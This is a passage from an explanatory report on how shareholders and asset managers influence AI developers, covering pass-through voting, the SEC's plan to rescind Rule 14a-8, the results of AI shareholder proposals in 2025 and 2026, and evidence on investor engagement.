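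When savers disagree, more of them may keep their votes than is good for the group, because each considers only their own benefit from delegating and not how a better-informed vote helps the others. Malenko and Malenko illustrate this with five savers and a manager who is right 75% of the time, so savers delegate when the strength of their view is below 0.5. The table uses their formula to split the average benefit per saver into its two sources, for a group in which most savers have mild views and for one in which most have strong views.

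| | Mostly mild views | Mostly strong views |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a saver delegates | 60% | 30% |
| Benefit from the manager's information | 0.221 | 0.132 |
| Benefit from matching savers' views | 0.031 | 0.109 |
| Total when savers can choose | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| Total if the manager casts every vote | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Total if every saver must vote | 0.103 | 0.145 |

Savers differ more in the second group, which makes matching their views more valuable. But more information is lost when they vote, and they would do better to leave every vote to the manager. The differences are small, though, and depend on the numbers chosen.

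Savers can also delegate too often. The manager casts all its votes on the same side, so when the result is close, most of the savers who voted for themselves are on the other side. One more saver who delegates may tip the result against them. If they feel very strongly, their loss can outweigh the benefit of the manager's better information, and in extreme cases even compulsory voting is best. If public debate about AI turns people with mild opinions into firm supporters or opponents, pass-through voting wastes more of the manager's knowledge. If the debate only makes committed people care more, the case for giving them a vote gets stronger.

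Research also costs money, and a manager with fewer votes has less reason to pay for it. Savers who expect the manager to do less research have less reason to delegate, which reduces its votes further. In the version of the model with research costs, one possible outcome is always that nobody delegates and the manager learns nothing, even if all savers want the same thing. Vanguard is far from that outcome. At BlackRock, where more of the money takes part, the incentive to study companies may have weakened a little. Smaller investors can sometimes make up for the loss, because when a large block of votes breaks up, a hedge fund has a better chance of deciding the result and more reason to study the question.

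Malenko and Malenko add a motive that managers leave out of their public statements. A client who strongly dislikes how a manager votes can take their money elsewhere. Offering a choice keeps that client's fees, so a manager may offer it even when savers as a group would be better off without it.

### Why savers' votes may be more extreme

Both left and right criticise large fund managers' middling positions on environmental and social questions. Persico and Ravina (2025), in *ESG Choice with Polarized Investors*, argue that these positions come from how the managers earn money. In their model, activist investors want companies to do a lot on these questions, sceptics want them to do little, and both invest more in companies whose stance they like. A large fund has clients of both kinds, many of whom cannot easily leave because their employer chose the fund. Its fees grow with the money invested,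 so its manager prefers the stance that attracts the most money overall, which lies between what the two groups want. A small fund competes for one group and votes as that group wishes.

For example, suppose the sceptics' ideal is 0, the activists' is 10, and both groups lose interest equally fast as a company moves away from their ideal. If sceptics have 55% of the buying power, a large manager chooses about 4.5. In a direct vote, the sceptics win and get 0. If a few investors change sides and the activists reach 55%, the manager moves to 5.5, but the result of a direct vote jumps from 0 to 10.

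Letting savers delegate their votes to people they trust, such as politicians or union leaders, would produce results as extreme as a direct vote, because the representatives would win votes by offering each group exactly what it wants. But delegation could raise turnout, which is why Persico and Ravina like the idea. They point out that about 60% of individual shareholders voted in a 2024 contest for seats on Disney's board, after both sides campaigned publicly.

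Trading shares can make the swings larger. If investors expect a company to take an activist stance, activists buy its shares and sceptics sell them, and the new owners then vote for that stance. *Trading and Shareholder Democracy* (Levit, Malenko and Maug, 2024) also finds that trading can give shareholders with extreme views more weight, and that the share price can rise while shareholders become worse off. Savers in an index fund cannot trade a single company's shares through the fund.

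Some evidence supports the model's starting points. Persico and Ravina cite research that places the voting records of the five largest US fund families near the middle of the range, with smaller families at both ends. When their own survey offered a choice between an ordinary index fund and one that spent part of its returns on carbon offsets, most Republicans chose the first and most Democrats the second. But the model's conclusion depends on there being almost no moderates. If most savers want outside testing of AI models and only a few want either a ban or no rules, the median saver is a moderate and a direct vote gives a moderate result. The surveys they cite are about climate, hiring and similar issues, so they don't show whether opinion on AI is polarized or mostly moderate.

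Shareholder proposals also limit the danger, because the winning side usually moves the company one step rather than to any position it likes. In the model, pass-through voting has no effect until one group directs more than half of all votes, and Vanguard savers direct far less than that.

Moderation is not always desirable. A manager who chooses the midpoint between two groups of clients is choosing the position that brings in the most money, which is not necessarily the safest. If a dangerous model needs a full set of tests, doing half of them may satisfy both groups and still leave the danger in place.

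### Whether companies should serve their owners' ethics

A manager that aims for the highest share price or the most fees may neglect something savers care about. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales argued in 2017 that companies should maximise shareholders' welfare, including shareholders' ethical concerns, rather than market value. They were answering Milton Friedman's view that a company should pursue profit within the rules and let its owners spend their own money on good causes.

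Friedman's division of labour works if owners can repair a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it. Suppose a developer would earn an extra $100 million by skipping some tests, which would expose strangers to $300 million of expected harm. If the owners could repair the harm for $50 million, the developer should skip the tests and the owners should pay for the repair. If nobody can repair it, only the developer can prevent it. Owners who mind $1 of harm to strangers as much as losing 40 cents of their own would count the harm as $120 million, so they would prefer to give up the $100 million and have the tests run. A manager who looks only at profit would vote to skip them.

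As Persico and Ravina summarise it, the argument applies when shareholders are socially responsible and companies are better placed than governments to deal with the harm. The evidence on the first condition is mixed. In a survey they cite, 25% of Vanguard's individual investors said that investing in ESG funds was the right thing to do, while 45% saw no specific reason to invest in them. Many savers seem willing to pay for their principles, but those principles differ, and none of this evidence concerns AI.

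The second condition holds for some AI decisions and not others:

- **Releasing a dangerous model.** The developer has the model before anyone else and can test it. Once it has published a model for anyone to download, neither its owners nor a government can recall every copy. This is the strongest case for the argument.
- **Selling to an army.** Some owners may object to profiting from weapons at all, and giving the profit away would not remove the objection. The argument applies here too, although owners are likely to disagree sharply.
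- **Replacing workers.** Governments can tax the gains and support people who lose their jobs. A single developer that held back would probably lose customers to its rivals without saving many jobs, so the argument is weak.

Managers may also misjudge what their own clients want. In Persico and Ravina's model, investors would be better off if companies did slightly more on environmental and social questions than the level that maximizes the share price. This result supports Hart and Zingales against the idea that a manager's middle position is good enough.

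Their argument still does not turn savers' votes into public input, because harm to people without shares counts only as far as the owners care about it, and the ethics of the largest owners count most. If Meta followed its shareholders' ethical views, weighted by their votes, it would mainly be following Mark Zuckerberg's. Assemblies of randomly chosen savers with one vote each would correct the weighting among savers but still leave out everyone else.

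## Getting a question about AI onto the ballot, and how it fares

Savers can vote only on questions that reach the ballot, and a question about AI usually gets there because a shareholder files a proposal. In the United States, someone with as little as $2,000 of a company's shares can file one under an SEC rule that the agency now wants to abolish. Shareholders rejected every AI proposal they voted on in the 2026 season. At Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, average support for such proposals fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026, according to Glass Lewis.

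### How to file a proposal

Rule 14a-8 makes a company include a qualifying proposal in its proxy statement, the document it sends to all shareholders before a meeting. Without the rule, a shareholder might have to pay to send voting papers to everyone else. To file, someone must have owned one of these amounts without interruption:

- $2,000 of the company's shares for three years
- $15,000 for two years
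- $25,000 for one year

Shareholders cannot add their holdings together to reach a threshold. Each can file one proposal of up to 500 words per meeting. The deadline is 120 days before the anniversary of the previous year's proxy statement. Alphabet's 2026 statement is dated 24 April, so proposals for its 2027 meeting should be due around 25 December 2026.

A saver cannot file a shareholder proposal through an index fund, and would have to buy shares directly and then wait. Someone who bought Anthropic shares when trading began in November 2026 cannot file a proposal at the company until November 2027, and will then need to own $25,000 worth of shares.

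A company that receives a proposal can put it to a vote, offer the filer something in return for withdrawing it, or claim that the rule allows it to leave the proposal out. Several of the permitted grounds matter for AI:

- The proposal concerns ordinary business, meaning decisions that managers make from day to day, or tries to control managers in too much detail. A proposal on a major policy issue can escape the first objection but not the second.
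- The subject accounts for less than 5% of the company's business and has no other significant connection with it.
- The company has already done most of what the proposal asks.
- State law does not let shareholders decide the matter.
- Shareholders voted on the same subject recently and gave it too little support. The minimum is 5% if they have voted on it once in the past five years, 15% if twice, and 25% if three times or more.

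The ordinary business ground for exclusion strongly influences how shareholders word AI proposals. Microsoft could probably exclude a proposal asking it not to release any model until an outside laboratory had tested it for 90 days. A proposal asking for a report on how Microsoft uses outside testing would have a better chance of reaching the ballot, and most AI proposals ask for reports.

Few proposals win a majority, and those that do usually don't bind the board. McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues (2026), in *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*, counted 334 votes on shareholder proposals in the year to June 2026. Thirteen passed, all on governance matters such as electing every director each year. All 170 proposals on social, environmental, pay and business questions failed.

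### SEC staff stop judging disputes

A company that wanted to exclude a proposal used to ask SEC staff whether they agreed it had grounds. If they disagreed, the company normally put the proposal on the ballot. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would not give their view on almost all of these requests during the 2026 season. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Zepralka, Perry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the staff cited a shortage of resources after that autumn's government shutdown and the large amount of guidance they had already published. Companies still had to give notice of an exclusion but no longer needed anyone's agreement.

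In August 2025, Microsoft asked the staff for permission to exclude a proposal from John Chevedden, a frequent filer, arguing that he had submitted it late. After the shutdown stopped the staff's replies, but before the announcement, Microsoft excluded the proposal without an answer, according to BCLP's *Shareholder proposal strategies during government shutdown or post shutdown bottleneck*. Chevedden responded by asking shareholders to vote against the director who chaired the board's governance committee.

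The change had a clear effect at Amazon. In 2025 the company tried to exclude twelve proposals. The staff agreed to exclude five, the filers withdrew three, and four went to a vote. In 2026 Amazon tried to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis does not list their subjects, so it is unclear whether any were about AI.

Other companies did not rush to follow. Alphabet filed one exclusion notice and Meta none. Mishra (2026), in *2026 U.S. Proxy Season in Focus*, gives figures from ISS for all environmental and social proposals at US companies, which include those on AI:

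| By 30 June | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 482 | 275 |
| Withdrawn by the filer | 132 (27%) | 54 (20%) |
| Left out by the company | 111 (23%) | 59 (21%) |
| On the ballot | 239 (50%) | 162 (59%) |

A proposal filed in 2026 was therefore a little more likely to reach a vote than one filed in 2025. The bigger change was a drop in filings. Submissions on all subjects, including governance, fell from 951 to about 789, according to Zepralka and colleagues. Mishra suggests several reasons, including the political climate, years of falling support and more private negotiation. But withdrawals, which often follow a successful negotiation, fell faster than filings. Mishra's explanation is that companies expected these proposals to do badly, so they had less reason to offer concessions.

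Now that the staff no longer judge exclusions, a filer who thinks one is wrong has to go to court. A few did so in 2026, and Zepralka and colleagues, who advise companies, report that the threat of a lawsuit made many companies more cautious. That threat protects filers with lawyers better than it protects an individual with $2,000 of shares. The staff have since stopped replying to exclusion requests altogether, and in *2026 Proxy Season Highlights* (2026), Cooley expects filers to fight exclusions more aggressively in 2027.

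### The plan to abolish the rule

On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 14a-8 entirely. Congress gave the SEC power over how companies ask shareholders for their votes, but the agency's main argument is now that deciding which proposals a company must include exceeds that power and intrudes on state law. It adds policy reasons in its fact sheet, *Rescission of Rule 14a-8 and Amendments to Rule 14a-4(c)* (2026). It argues that the benefits that once justified the rule have not materialised or matter less today, that the rule makes the SEC judge questions of state law that others should decide, and that having a federal rule has discouraged states and companies from writing their own.

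Two further changes would weaken filers. Management currently faces limits on using other shareholders' proxies to vote against a proposal that is raised at the meeting but is not in the company's papers. The new rule would let management do so more often, unless a shareholder ticked a box to prevent it. The SEC would also stop accepting notices of exempt solicitation (SEC, 2026), which are public letters that shareholders file to win support for a proposal. Chevedden used one against Microsoft's director, and the groups behind a human rights proposal on Microsoft's December 2026 ballot also used one.

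Opponents of the rule focus on its costs and benefits. In *Lobby Day*, a set of talking points for people lobbying Congress, McRitchie (2026) notes that the SEC expects companies to save about $39.6 million a year, or roughly $49,000 per proposal, but puts no dollar value on any benefit of the rule. He cites research linking the passage of a governance proposal to a 1.3% rise in the company's share price. That is a large benefit compared with $49,000, but it comes from proposals that passed and changed how shareholders control the company, so it doesn't show that a defeated request for a report on AI is worth anything to investors. The better argument for AI proposals is that they give outsiders one of the few ways to ask a board a question in public.

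Ceres, a nonprofit that works with investors on climate and sustainability, also asked the SEC in November to withdraw the plan. Many investors worry about what states would do instead. Legislatures in Delaware, Texas and elsewhere would have to decide the question for the first time in 80 years, according to Law360's *Investors Wary Of State Shareholder Proposal Retrenchment*, and might compete to attract companies by offering shareholders the fewest rights. Boards can often change a company's bylaws without a shareholder vote, so a company could set its own terms where state law allowed.

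The comment period closed on 20 November 2026. The rule is still in force in early December, but McRitchie warns that a final vote could come before the 2027 season. Experts quoted in *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) say lawsuits could then suspend the rescission. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta hold their meetings in late May and early June, so anyone filing an AI proposal there this winter cannot be sure the rule will still protect them in spring.

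Microsoft has promised to preserve shareholders' right to file proposals through 2027 (Holloway, 2026, *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027*). It made the promise in a settlement with the National Legal and Policy Center (NLPC), a conservative group that had filed a proposal on the subject. The NLPC has filed the same request at Procter & Gamble and Oracle (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*).

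### How AI proposals have done

The number of AI proposals depends on how they are defined. Zepralka and colleagues found 20 in the 2026 season, up from 12 in 2024. Support ranged from 0% to 26%, with a median of about 10%. Mishra found 18, of which 13 reached a vote. Most were at a few technology companies. The table gives the main results at four AI developers. For Alphabet and Meta, it also includes an estimate of support among outside shareholders, which removes the founders' votes using the formula given earlier.

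| Request | Company and meeting | Support | Outside support |
|---|---|---|---|
| How data centres and AI affect emissions targets | Amazon, 2026 | 18.4% | – |
| | Alphabet, 2026 | 7.4% | 16% |
| | Meta, 2026 | 6.9% | 18% |
| Risks of improper data use in AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 12.3% | 26% |
| | Meta, 2026 | 10.2% | 26% |
| | Microsoft, 2025 | 13.4% | – |
| Make the audit committee responsible for AI | Alphabet, 2026 | 3.7% | 8% |
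| Data centres in countries with poor human rights records | Microsoft, 2025 | 27.5% | – |
| Whether customers misuse AI and cloud services | Microsoft, 2025 | 26.3% | – |
| AI tools for oil and gas production | Microsoft, 2025 | 8.8% | – |
| Political and religious bias in generative AI | Microsoft, 2025 | 0.7% | – |

The Microsoft figures come from the final vote counts Microsoft (2025) published after its December 2025 meeting. Its next meeting is on 8 December 2026.

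AI proposals also failed at companies that are not major AI developers. Shopify's shareholders voted down a proposal on responsible AI in June 2026, after the board called it a "solution in search of a problem" (McLauchlan, 2026, *Shopify shareholders vote down responsible AI proposal*). Walmart's investors rejected a proposal for a report on how AI affects its workers the same month (Reuters, 2026, *Walmart investors reject AI workplace report*).

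Average support for AI proposals fell from 9.8% in 2025 to 7.6% in 2026, probably mainly because filers added unpopular requests. These included the one on Alphabet's audit committee and another asking Amazon to set up an AI advisory council focused on workers. Glass Lewis reports support for the Amazon council as 0.001%, or one vote in 100,000, which is so low that it may be a misprint. Requests that came back for a second year received similar support, which suggests that investors did not become more hostile to AI proposals. Support for the data request went from 9.9% to 10.2% at Meta and from 12.4% to 12.3% at Alphabet, and support for the emissions request at Amazon fell from 20.1% to 18.4%.

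The data request won 36% of the vote at Microsoft in 2024, according to the National Legal and Policy Center's *NLPC Again Presses Microsoft to Increase AI Risk Transparency* (2025). Support fell to 13.4% in 2025.

These results also affect what can go on the ballot next year, even if Rule 14a-8 survives. A subject that shareholders have voted on twice needs 15% support to return. If 2025 and 2026 were the only votes on the data request at Alphabet and Meta, both companies can now leave it out. The minimum is much harder to reach because founders' votes count towards the total. At Meta, reaching 15% of all votes takes 38% of the outside vote. After a third vote the minimum rises to 25%, which takes 64% of the outside vote at Meta, so the company could leave out a subject that most outside shareholders support.

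### Why support is low

Founder votes explain most of the difference between companies. When they are counted, the emissions request appears more than twice as popular at Amazon as at Meta or Alphabet. Without them, support is between 16% and 18% at all three. But founder votes cannot explain why support is so low everywhere. Even if every AI proposal in the 2026 average had been at Meta, where excluding founder votes raises support the most, the 7.6% average would equal only 19% of the outside vote. Microsoft has no controlling founder, and its shareholders rejected all of these requests too.

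Support depends heavily on what a proposal requests. Glass Lewis concludes that investors do not like to override a board unless the filer has identified a clear problem and a sensible solution. The Alphabet votes are consistent with this, since about 26% of outside shareholders supported a report on data risks, but only 8% supported telling the board which committee should oversee AI. Audit committees already have a lot of work, so a shareholder who cares about AI oversight could reasonably have voted against giving them more. Mishra also finds that more of the environmental and social proposals on ballots were prescriptive, and that some investors think companies now disclose enough. The boards of Alphabet, Amazon and Meta opposed the emissions request by arguing that their companies already disclose enough.

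Proxy advisers may reinforce these judgments. According to the law firm Cooley, social proposals at large and mid-sized US companies averaged 34% support in 2026 when ISS backed them and 10% when it opposed them. Cooley cautions that this is only a correlation, since ISS may favour proposals that investors would have backed anyway. The gap nearly equals the drop in support for the data request at Microsoft, so a changed recommendation could explain that drop, but this is a guess.

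The large index managers matter most at companies without a controlling founder. Raimonde (2026) writes in *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street have all pulled back from supporting environmental and social measures. Vanguard has the clearest record, having sided with company boards on all but one of the environmental and social proposals that Brav and colleagues studied from the year to June 2025. That year included Amazon's 2025 meeting, so Vanguard almost certainly opposed the emissions request there. Funds file their voting records every year, and those for meetings in the first half of 2026 were due by September, so a saver can check how a particular fund voted on each AI proposal.

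The Big Three cast nearly a quarter of all votes at large companies, according to an estimate quoted in the INDEX Act announcement. If all three opposed Microsoft's human rights proposals in 2025, their support would have raised the result from about 27% to about half, and the proposals might have passed. The data request would still have failed, with less than 40%. By this rough calculation, the managers' retreat could have decided the two most popular requests at Microsoft, but not the others.

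Many individual shareholders did not vote. The owners of about 1.14 billion Microsoft shares held through brokers, 18% of the shares represented at the meeting, sent no instructions on the shareholder proposals. Even if all those shares had supported the request on data centres and human rights, support would have reached only 41%.

Some shareholders vote against AI proposals because they disagree with them. Two proposals at Microsoft that warned of censorship, including the one on political and religious bias in generative AI, each won less than 1% of the vote. (PRI's *Report on Risks of Censorship in Generative Artificial Intelligence at Microsoft Corporation* gives the wording.) Proposals like these, from conservative critics of corporate social policies, averaged about 1.6% across all companies in 2026, by Mishra's count. NLPC's data request also came from a conservative group, but it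 won more support from outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta than any other AI proposal, perhaps because people with very different politics dislike companies taking data without permission.

The proposal on customers' misuse of Microsoft's technology divided investors more bitterly, and better drafting would not have settled the disagreement. It asked Microsoft to report on how well it detects customers, such as armies, who use its AI and cloud services to violate human rights. Supporters pointed to the Israeli military's use of Microsoft's cloud in Gaza. ADL, a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, called the proposal an anti-Israel campaign and welcomed its defeat, but some members of the Jewish Investor Network had helped to file it. A major proxy adviser and Norway's sovereign wealth fund also supported it.

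Weak drafting and real disagreement explain most of the defeats. Founders' votes made the losses at Alphabet and Meta look worse than they were, and asset managers may have decided the closest votes at Microsoft. But at least 70% of the votes cast on each AI request at Microsoft were against it, a far larger share than the Big Three hold.

### The questions that nobody has asked

Glass Lewis, Mishra, and Zepralka and colleagues list subjects of AI proposals, including misinformation, privacy, discrimination, data centres, military use and jobs. None of the three lists includes catastrophic risk, testing before release or the pace of development.

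The public seems to care about those subjects. In a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. The question was about governments, so it doesn't show that the same people want shareholders to slow a company down or would accept lower returns as a result. But savers who hold that view have had no chance to vote on it at an AI developer. The data request partly covers data security, and nothing on these lists covers AI safety.

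Low support for AI proposals is therefore weak evidence about how investors would vote on a safety proposal. A shareholder who opposed a report on oil and gas software might well support one on how Microsoft tests models that could help someone build a weapon.

The filers probably explain part of the gap. The groups behind the main proposals include Catholic and Presbyterian organisations, the environmental nonprofit As You Sow, the investment firm Trillium and NLPC. They file on subjects they already worked on before AI, such as climate, human rights and political bias. The rule also discourages some requests. Slowing training or delaying a release is a core management decision, so the company would have a strong case that a proposal to do either concerns ordinary business.

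Someone who wanted to test investors' views on safety could model a proposal on the requests that did best. It could ask Alphabet or Microsoft to report which outside organisations tested its most powerful models before release, what access they had, and whether the company changed anything as a result. This would request information about a specific risk and leave decisions to the board. The proposal could still fail badly, and a company that already publishes safety reports would argue that it has done what the proposal asks. But 5% support, equivalent at Meta to about 13% of the outside vote, would be enough to bring it back for a second vote.

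### What companies did in response

A company can respond to a shareholder proposal even if the proposal fails or never goes to a vote. In 2022 the Congregation of the Sisters of St. Joseph of Peace asked Microsoft to report on whether its lobbying matched its principles on AI, human rights and racial justice. The congregation withdrew the proposal after Microsoft promised to disclose more about its lobbying and to check whether that lobbying matched its values, according to Open MIC's *Microsoft Pledges to Improve Lobbying Disclosures in Agreement with Investors* (2022). This is the clearest case of a proposal on AI policy leading to a commitment, although the commitment covered how Microsoft tries to influence laws and not how it builds or sells AI.

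The proposal on misuse by customers came closer to Microsoft's business decisions, but it is much harder to say what it achieved. According to *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*, a statement in favour of the proposal, shareholders filed it on 1 July 2025, and *The Guardian* reported on 25 September that Microsoft had restricted the Israeli military's use of some of its technology. Journalists had earlier revealed that the military had used the technology for mass surveillance of Palestinians. The proposal won 26% of the vote in December, and Microsoft published a summary of its review of the matter in June 2026.

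Microsoft had therefore imposed the restrictions before anyone voted. Its employees had been raising the same concerns since 2024, and the press investigation alone might have been enough to prompt the restrictions. The shareholders may have added pressure to publish the summary, but nobody can tell whether Microsoft would have published it without them. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) criticizes the summary for omitting the review's methods, its specific findings, and whether surveillance data helped to choose targets in Gaza.

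The shareholders who filed the proposal again for the December 2026 meeting own more than $300 million of Microsoft shares, up from $80 million the year before. One of them says that 56% of non-insider shareholders supported a human rights assessment in a vote at Palantir, which sells data and AI software to armies and police forces. If that figure is right, investors will support a request about how customers use AI far more readily than one about how a board organises its committees.

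Other large votes have changed little. NLPC reports that Microsoft made "minimal changes" to its AI reporting after the data request won 36% of the vote in 2024. NLPC wanted shareholders to back the request again, so it had reason to play down any progress. At Amazon, a fifth of the votes supported the emissions request in 2025. The board opposed it again in 2026, and the company pointed out that support had fallen.

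Kelly Poole of As You Sow, which helped file the emissions requests, told Raimonde that the percentage matters less than the chance to signal concern and inform other investors. Campaigns have worked this way on ordinary governance questions. Raimonde credits investors with prompting FedEx to review its severance pay for executives and with helping to persuade Netflix to hold annual elections for its directors. Those changes cost the companies little, whereas powering Amazon's data centres without new fossil fuels, Poole's eventual aim, would cost far more.

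Climate campaigners have already tried to win that kind of change through investors. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group, set out to make banks and large polluters keep their voluntary promises to cut emissions. In May 2026 it announced that it was closing, having found that the approach "only works at the margins" without broader legal and regulatory action.

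## What asset managers' engagement changes at companies

Most savers never choose a voting policy, so any influence they have on an AI developer comes through their asset manager's stewardship team. Investors have changed companies through private letters and meetings, but the best evidence comes from campaigns that combined a simple request with a credible threat. The largest index managers have been warier of making threats since February 2025, when the SEC's staff tightened their guidance on how much a "passive" investor can pressure a company. So far, large investors have mostly asked AI developers for better board oversight and more disclosure.

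### From a first meeting to a vote against a director

Suppose a manager wants Microsoft to publish which outside organisations test its AI models. An engagement would usually go like this:

1. The manager picks Microsoft, probably because it is a large holding, and decides what to ask for.
2. It writes to the company and meets executives or a director to explain the request and hear the reply.
3. If nothing changes, it escalates by writing to the whole board, criticising the company in public or supporting a shareholder proposal on the subject.
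4. As a last resort, it votes against the directors it holds responsible.

An index fund has to keep its shares, so voting is the only serious threat it can make, whereas an active manager, which chooses its own investments, can also sell.

BlackRock's *2026 Global Voting Spotlight* (2026) reports that in the year to June 2026, the team responsible for its index funds held 2,642 engagements with 2,018 companies. The team voted at 12,296 companies, so it spoke to about one in six. Those it spoke to made up around 70% of the value of clients' shares, so large AI developers are likely to get a meeting. But the team met about three-quarters of the 2,018 companies only once during the year.

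The team has just over 60 people, who each handle an average of about 44 engagements and more than 2,500 votes a year. Many of the votes are routine, but nobody with that workload can spend long on how one developer tests its models.

BlackRock also counts its engagements by subject. Strategy and finances came up in 2,292 engagements, board quality in 1,629, and companies' effects on people in 901. Each engagement counts the same whether or not the company changed anything afterward.

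The last step, declining to support directors, is more common than the word "passive" suggests. BlackRock did so at 1,819 companies because of concerns about the board's independence, and at 596 because of executive pay. Its other main reasons were the board's make-up and directors with too many other jobs. A director who had supervised AI badly could still get BlackRock's vote if none of these concerns applied.

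### What the manager earns when a company improves

Whether managers have enough reason to do this work well is one of the longest-running disputes in corporate governance. It starts from a simple calculation. If a manager's funds hold *H* in a company, engagement raises the company's value by a proportion *g*, and the funds charge an annual fee *f*, then:

extra fee per year = H × g × f

The table compares an index manager with a very large holding in an AI developer and an active manager with a much smaller one. The holdings and the active manager's fee are hypothetical, and the index manager's fee is what BlackRock charges for its S&P 500 fund.

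| | Index manager | Active manager |
|---|---|---|
| Holding | $200 billion | $2 billion |
| Gain if the company's value rises by 1% | $2 billion | $20 million |
| Annual fee | 0.03% | 0.60% |
| Extra fee per year | $600,000 | $120,000 |

Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, focus on how little of the gain from engagement the manager keeps. In the example, savers gain $2 billion, while the index manager gets $600,000 a year and pays the whole cost of an engagement that also benefits rival funds. Bebchuk and Hirst estimated that each of the Big Three spent less than 0.2% of its fee income on stewardship, and found that none of them had submitted any of the nearly 4,000 shareholder proposals filed from 2008 to 2017.

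They think managers also have reasons to be lenient with executives. A manager may want to run a company's workplace pension plan, and a firm that holds large stakes in almost every listed company risks a political backlash if it uses its influence forcefully. *The Case Against Passive Shareholder Voting* (Lund 2018) adds that an active manager learns about a company while deciding whether to buy its shares. An index manager never makes that decision, so it has to pay separately for the same knowledge. Lund would restrict index funds' voting for this reason.

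Kahan and Rock (2020), in *Index Funds and Corporate Governance*, reply that index managers should be compared with other shareholders, most of whom have even less reason to engage. The index manager in the table charges a twentieth of the active manager's fee but still earns five times as much from the improvement, because its stake is a hundred times larger. It can also spread the cost of studying a common problem, such as how to pay a chief executive, across thousands of companies.

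In *Institutional Investors and Corporate Governance*, Lewellen and Lewellen (2022) estimated that in 2017 the average institution gained $129,000 a year in fees when one of its holdings rose by 1%. This counts fees on both the larger holding and the new money that better performance attracts. The figure ranged from $19,600 for holdings in small companies to $307,600 for large ones, which is enough to pay for some staff time on engagement with a large company but very little with a small one.

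Both sides can be right, because managers seem to have enough reason to do some stewardship at their largest holdings, but much less than would benefit their savers. The case for this work is strongest at the largest AI developers. If an engagement has a one-in-five chance of earning the index manager $600,000 a year, its expected value is $120,000 a year for as long as the money stays in the funds. At that rate, the manager would recover the $300,000 cost of an AI specialist in two and a half years.

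This calculation only covers changes that raise the share price. Suppose outside testing costs the developer $1 billion and mainly protects people who own no shares. If a manager's funds own 7% of the company, the funds' holding would fall by up to $70 million and the manager's annual fees by up to $21,000. The manager would hardly notice the loss, but it would have no financial reason to ask for the testing. On questions like this, a manager's behaviour probably depends less on fees than on which clients and politicians it fears upsetting.

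### Which campaigns changed something

Researchers can rarely tell whether a company changed because an investor asked, since investors choose companies they expect to listen. In *The Impact of Climate Engagement*, Heeb and Kölbel (2024) solved this by having an index provider write to 300 companies selected at random from 1,227. The letter encouraged each company, if it wanted to stay in the provider's climate indexes, to commit to a science-based climate target, which is a plan to cut emissions in line with international climate goals.

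After a year, 21.0% of the companies that got the letter had made the commitment, compared with 15.7% of the others. The 300 letters therefore produced about 16 extra commitments, or one for every 19 sent. Because the companies were selected at random, this is the strongest evidence that engagement can cause a change. But the companies only promised to set a target, and the study didn't measure whether emissions fell. The sender could also threaten to remove a company from an index, which the manager of an ordinary index fund cannot do.

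The best evidence on the Big Three themselves concerns women on boards. In 2017 they began campaigning for more female directors and voted against directors at companies that did not respond. *The Big Three and Board Gender Diversity* (Gormley, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) compares companies in which the three held larger stakes with those in which they held smaller ones. It estimates that the campaigns led US companies to add at least two and a half times as many female directors in 2019 as in 2016. Companies also promoted more women to important positions on the board. The estimate assumes that the two groups of companies would have followed similar paths without the campaigns, which is plausible but impossible to prove.

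Investors have also changed companies' physical operations. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2021) examines a campaign by New York City's pension funds to let long-term shareholders nominate directors, which targeted some companies because of their environmental records. Factories and power plants owned by those companies cut their toxic releases and greenhouse gas emissions compared with similar sites elsewhere. The companies paid for equipment to reduce pollution, and nearby air quality improved. The funds did not choose their targets at random, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, but pollution readings are much harder to fake than a policy document.

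Other well-known studies show only a correlation between engagement and improvement. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Azar, Duro et al., 2021) found that the three managers focused their engagement on large companies with high emissions, and that companies in which they held bigger stakes later emitted less. The correlation grew stronger as the managers made public commitments on climate. But customers, regulators and other investors were pressing the same large companies at the time, and ownership data cannot separate their influence from the Big Three's.

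*Active Ownership* (Dimson, Karakaş and Li, 2015) analyzes one large investor's private records of 2,152 engagements with US companies between 1999 and 2009. By the investor's own assessment, 18% succeeded, typically after a year and a half and two or three rounds of contact. In the year after a successful engagement began, the company's shares outperformed those of similar-sized companies by about 7%. Shares did not outperform after failed engagements. The changes may have been valuable, or companies that were already improving may have found it easier to agree.

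*Decarbonizing Institutional Investor Portfolios* (Atta-Darkua, Glossner and colleagues, 2023) found that investors who had joined climate initiatives lowered their portfolios' emissions mainly by holding different companies, rather than by getting the companies they already owned to cut theirs.

The more convincing successes all involved a way to penalize companies or their directors. The index provider could drop a company, the Big Three could vote out directors, and New York's funds wanted the power to nominate new ones. Without a penalty, even a large group of investors may achieve little. Climate Action 100+ is a coalition founded in 2017 to press the largest emitters to cut emissions and disclose more. Hart Energy reported that directors still won re-election with more than 95% of votes on average at 15 companies the coalition considered laggards for having no 2050 net-zero target.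 An adviser at a Dutch fund manager in the coalition complained that many managers did not even share its goals.

The coalition Climate Action 100+ reports a better result at Centrica, a British energy company. After discussions with investors, Centrica published a plan in January 2025 that quantified how it would cut emissions, and more shareholders supported it at that year's meeting. The coalition is describing its own success, and the improvement it reports is a clearer plan.

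For AI, these studies suggest that investors have the best chance with requests that cost the company little and are easy to check, such as publishing the names of outside testers. Postponing a profitable model would cost far more, and nothing in this research shows that engagement can get a company to give up a major source of income.

### What large investors ask of AI developers

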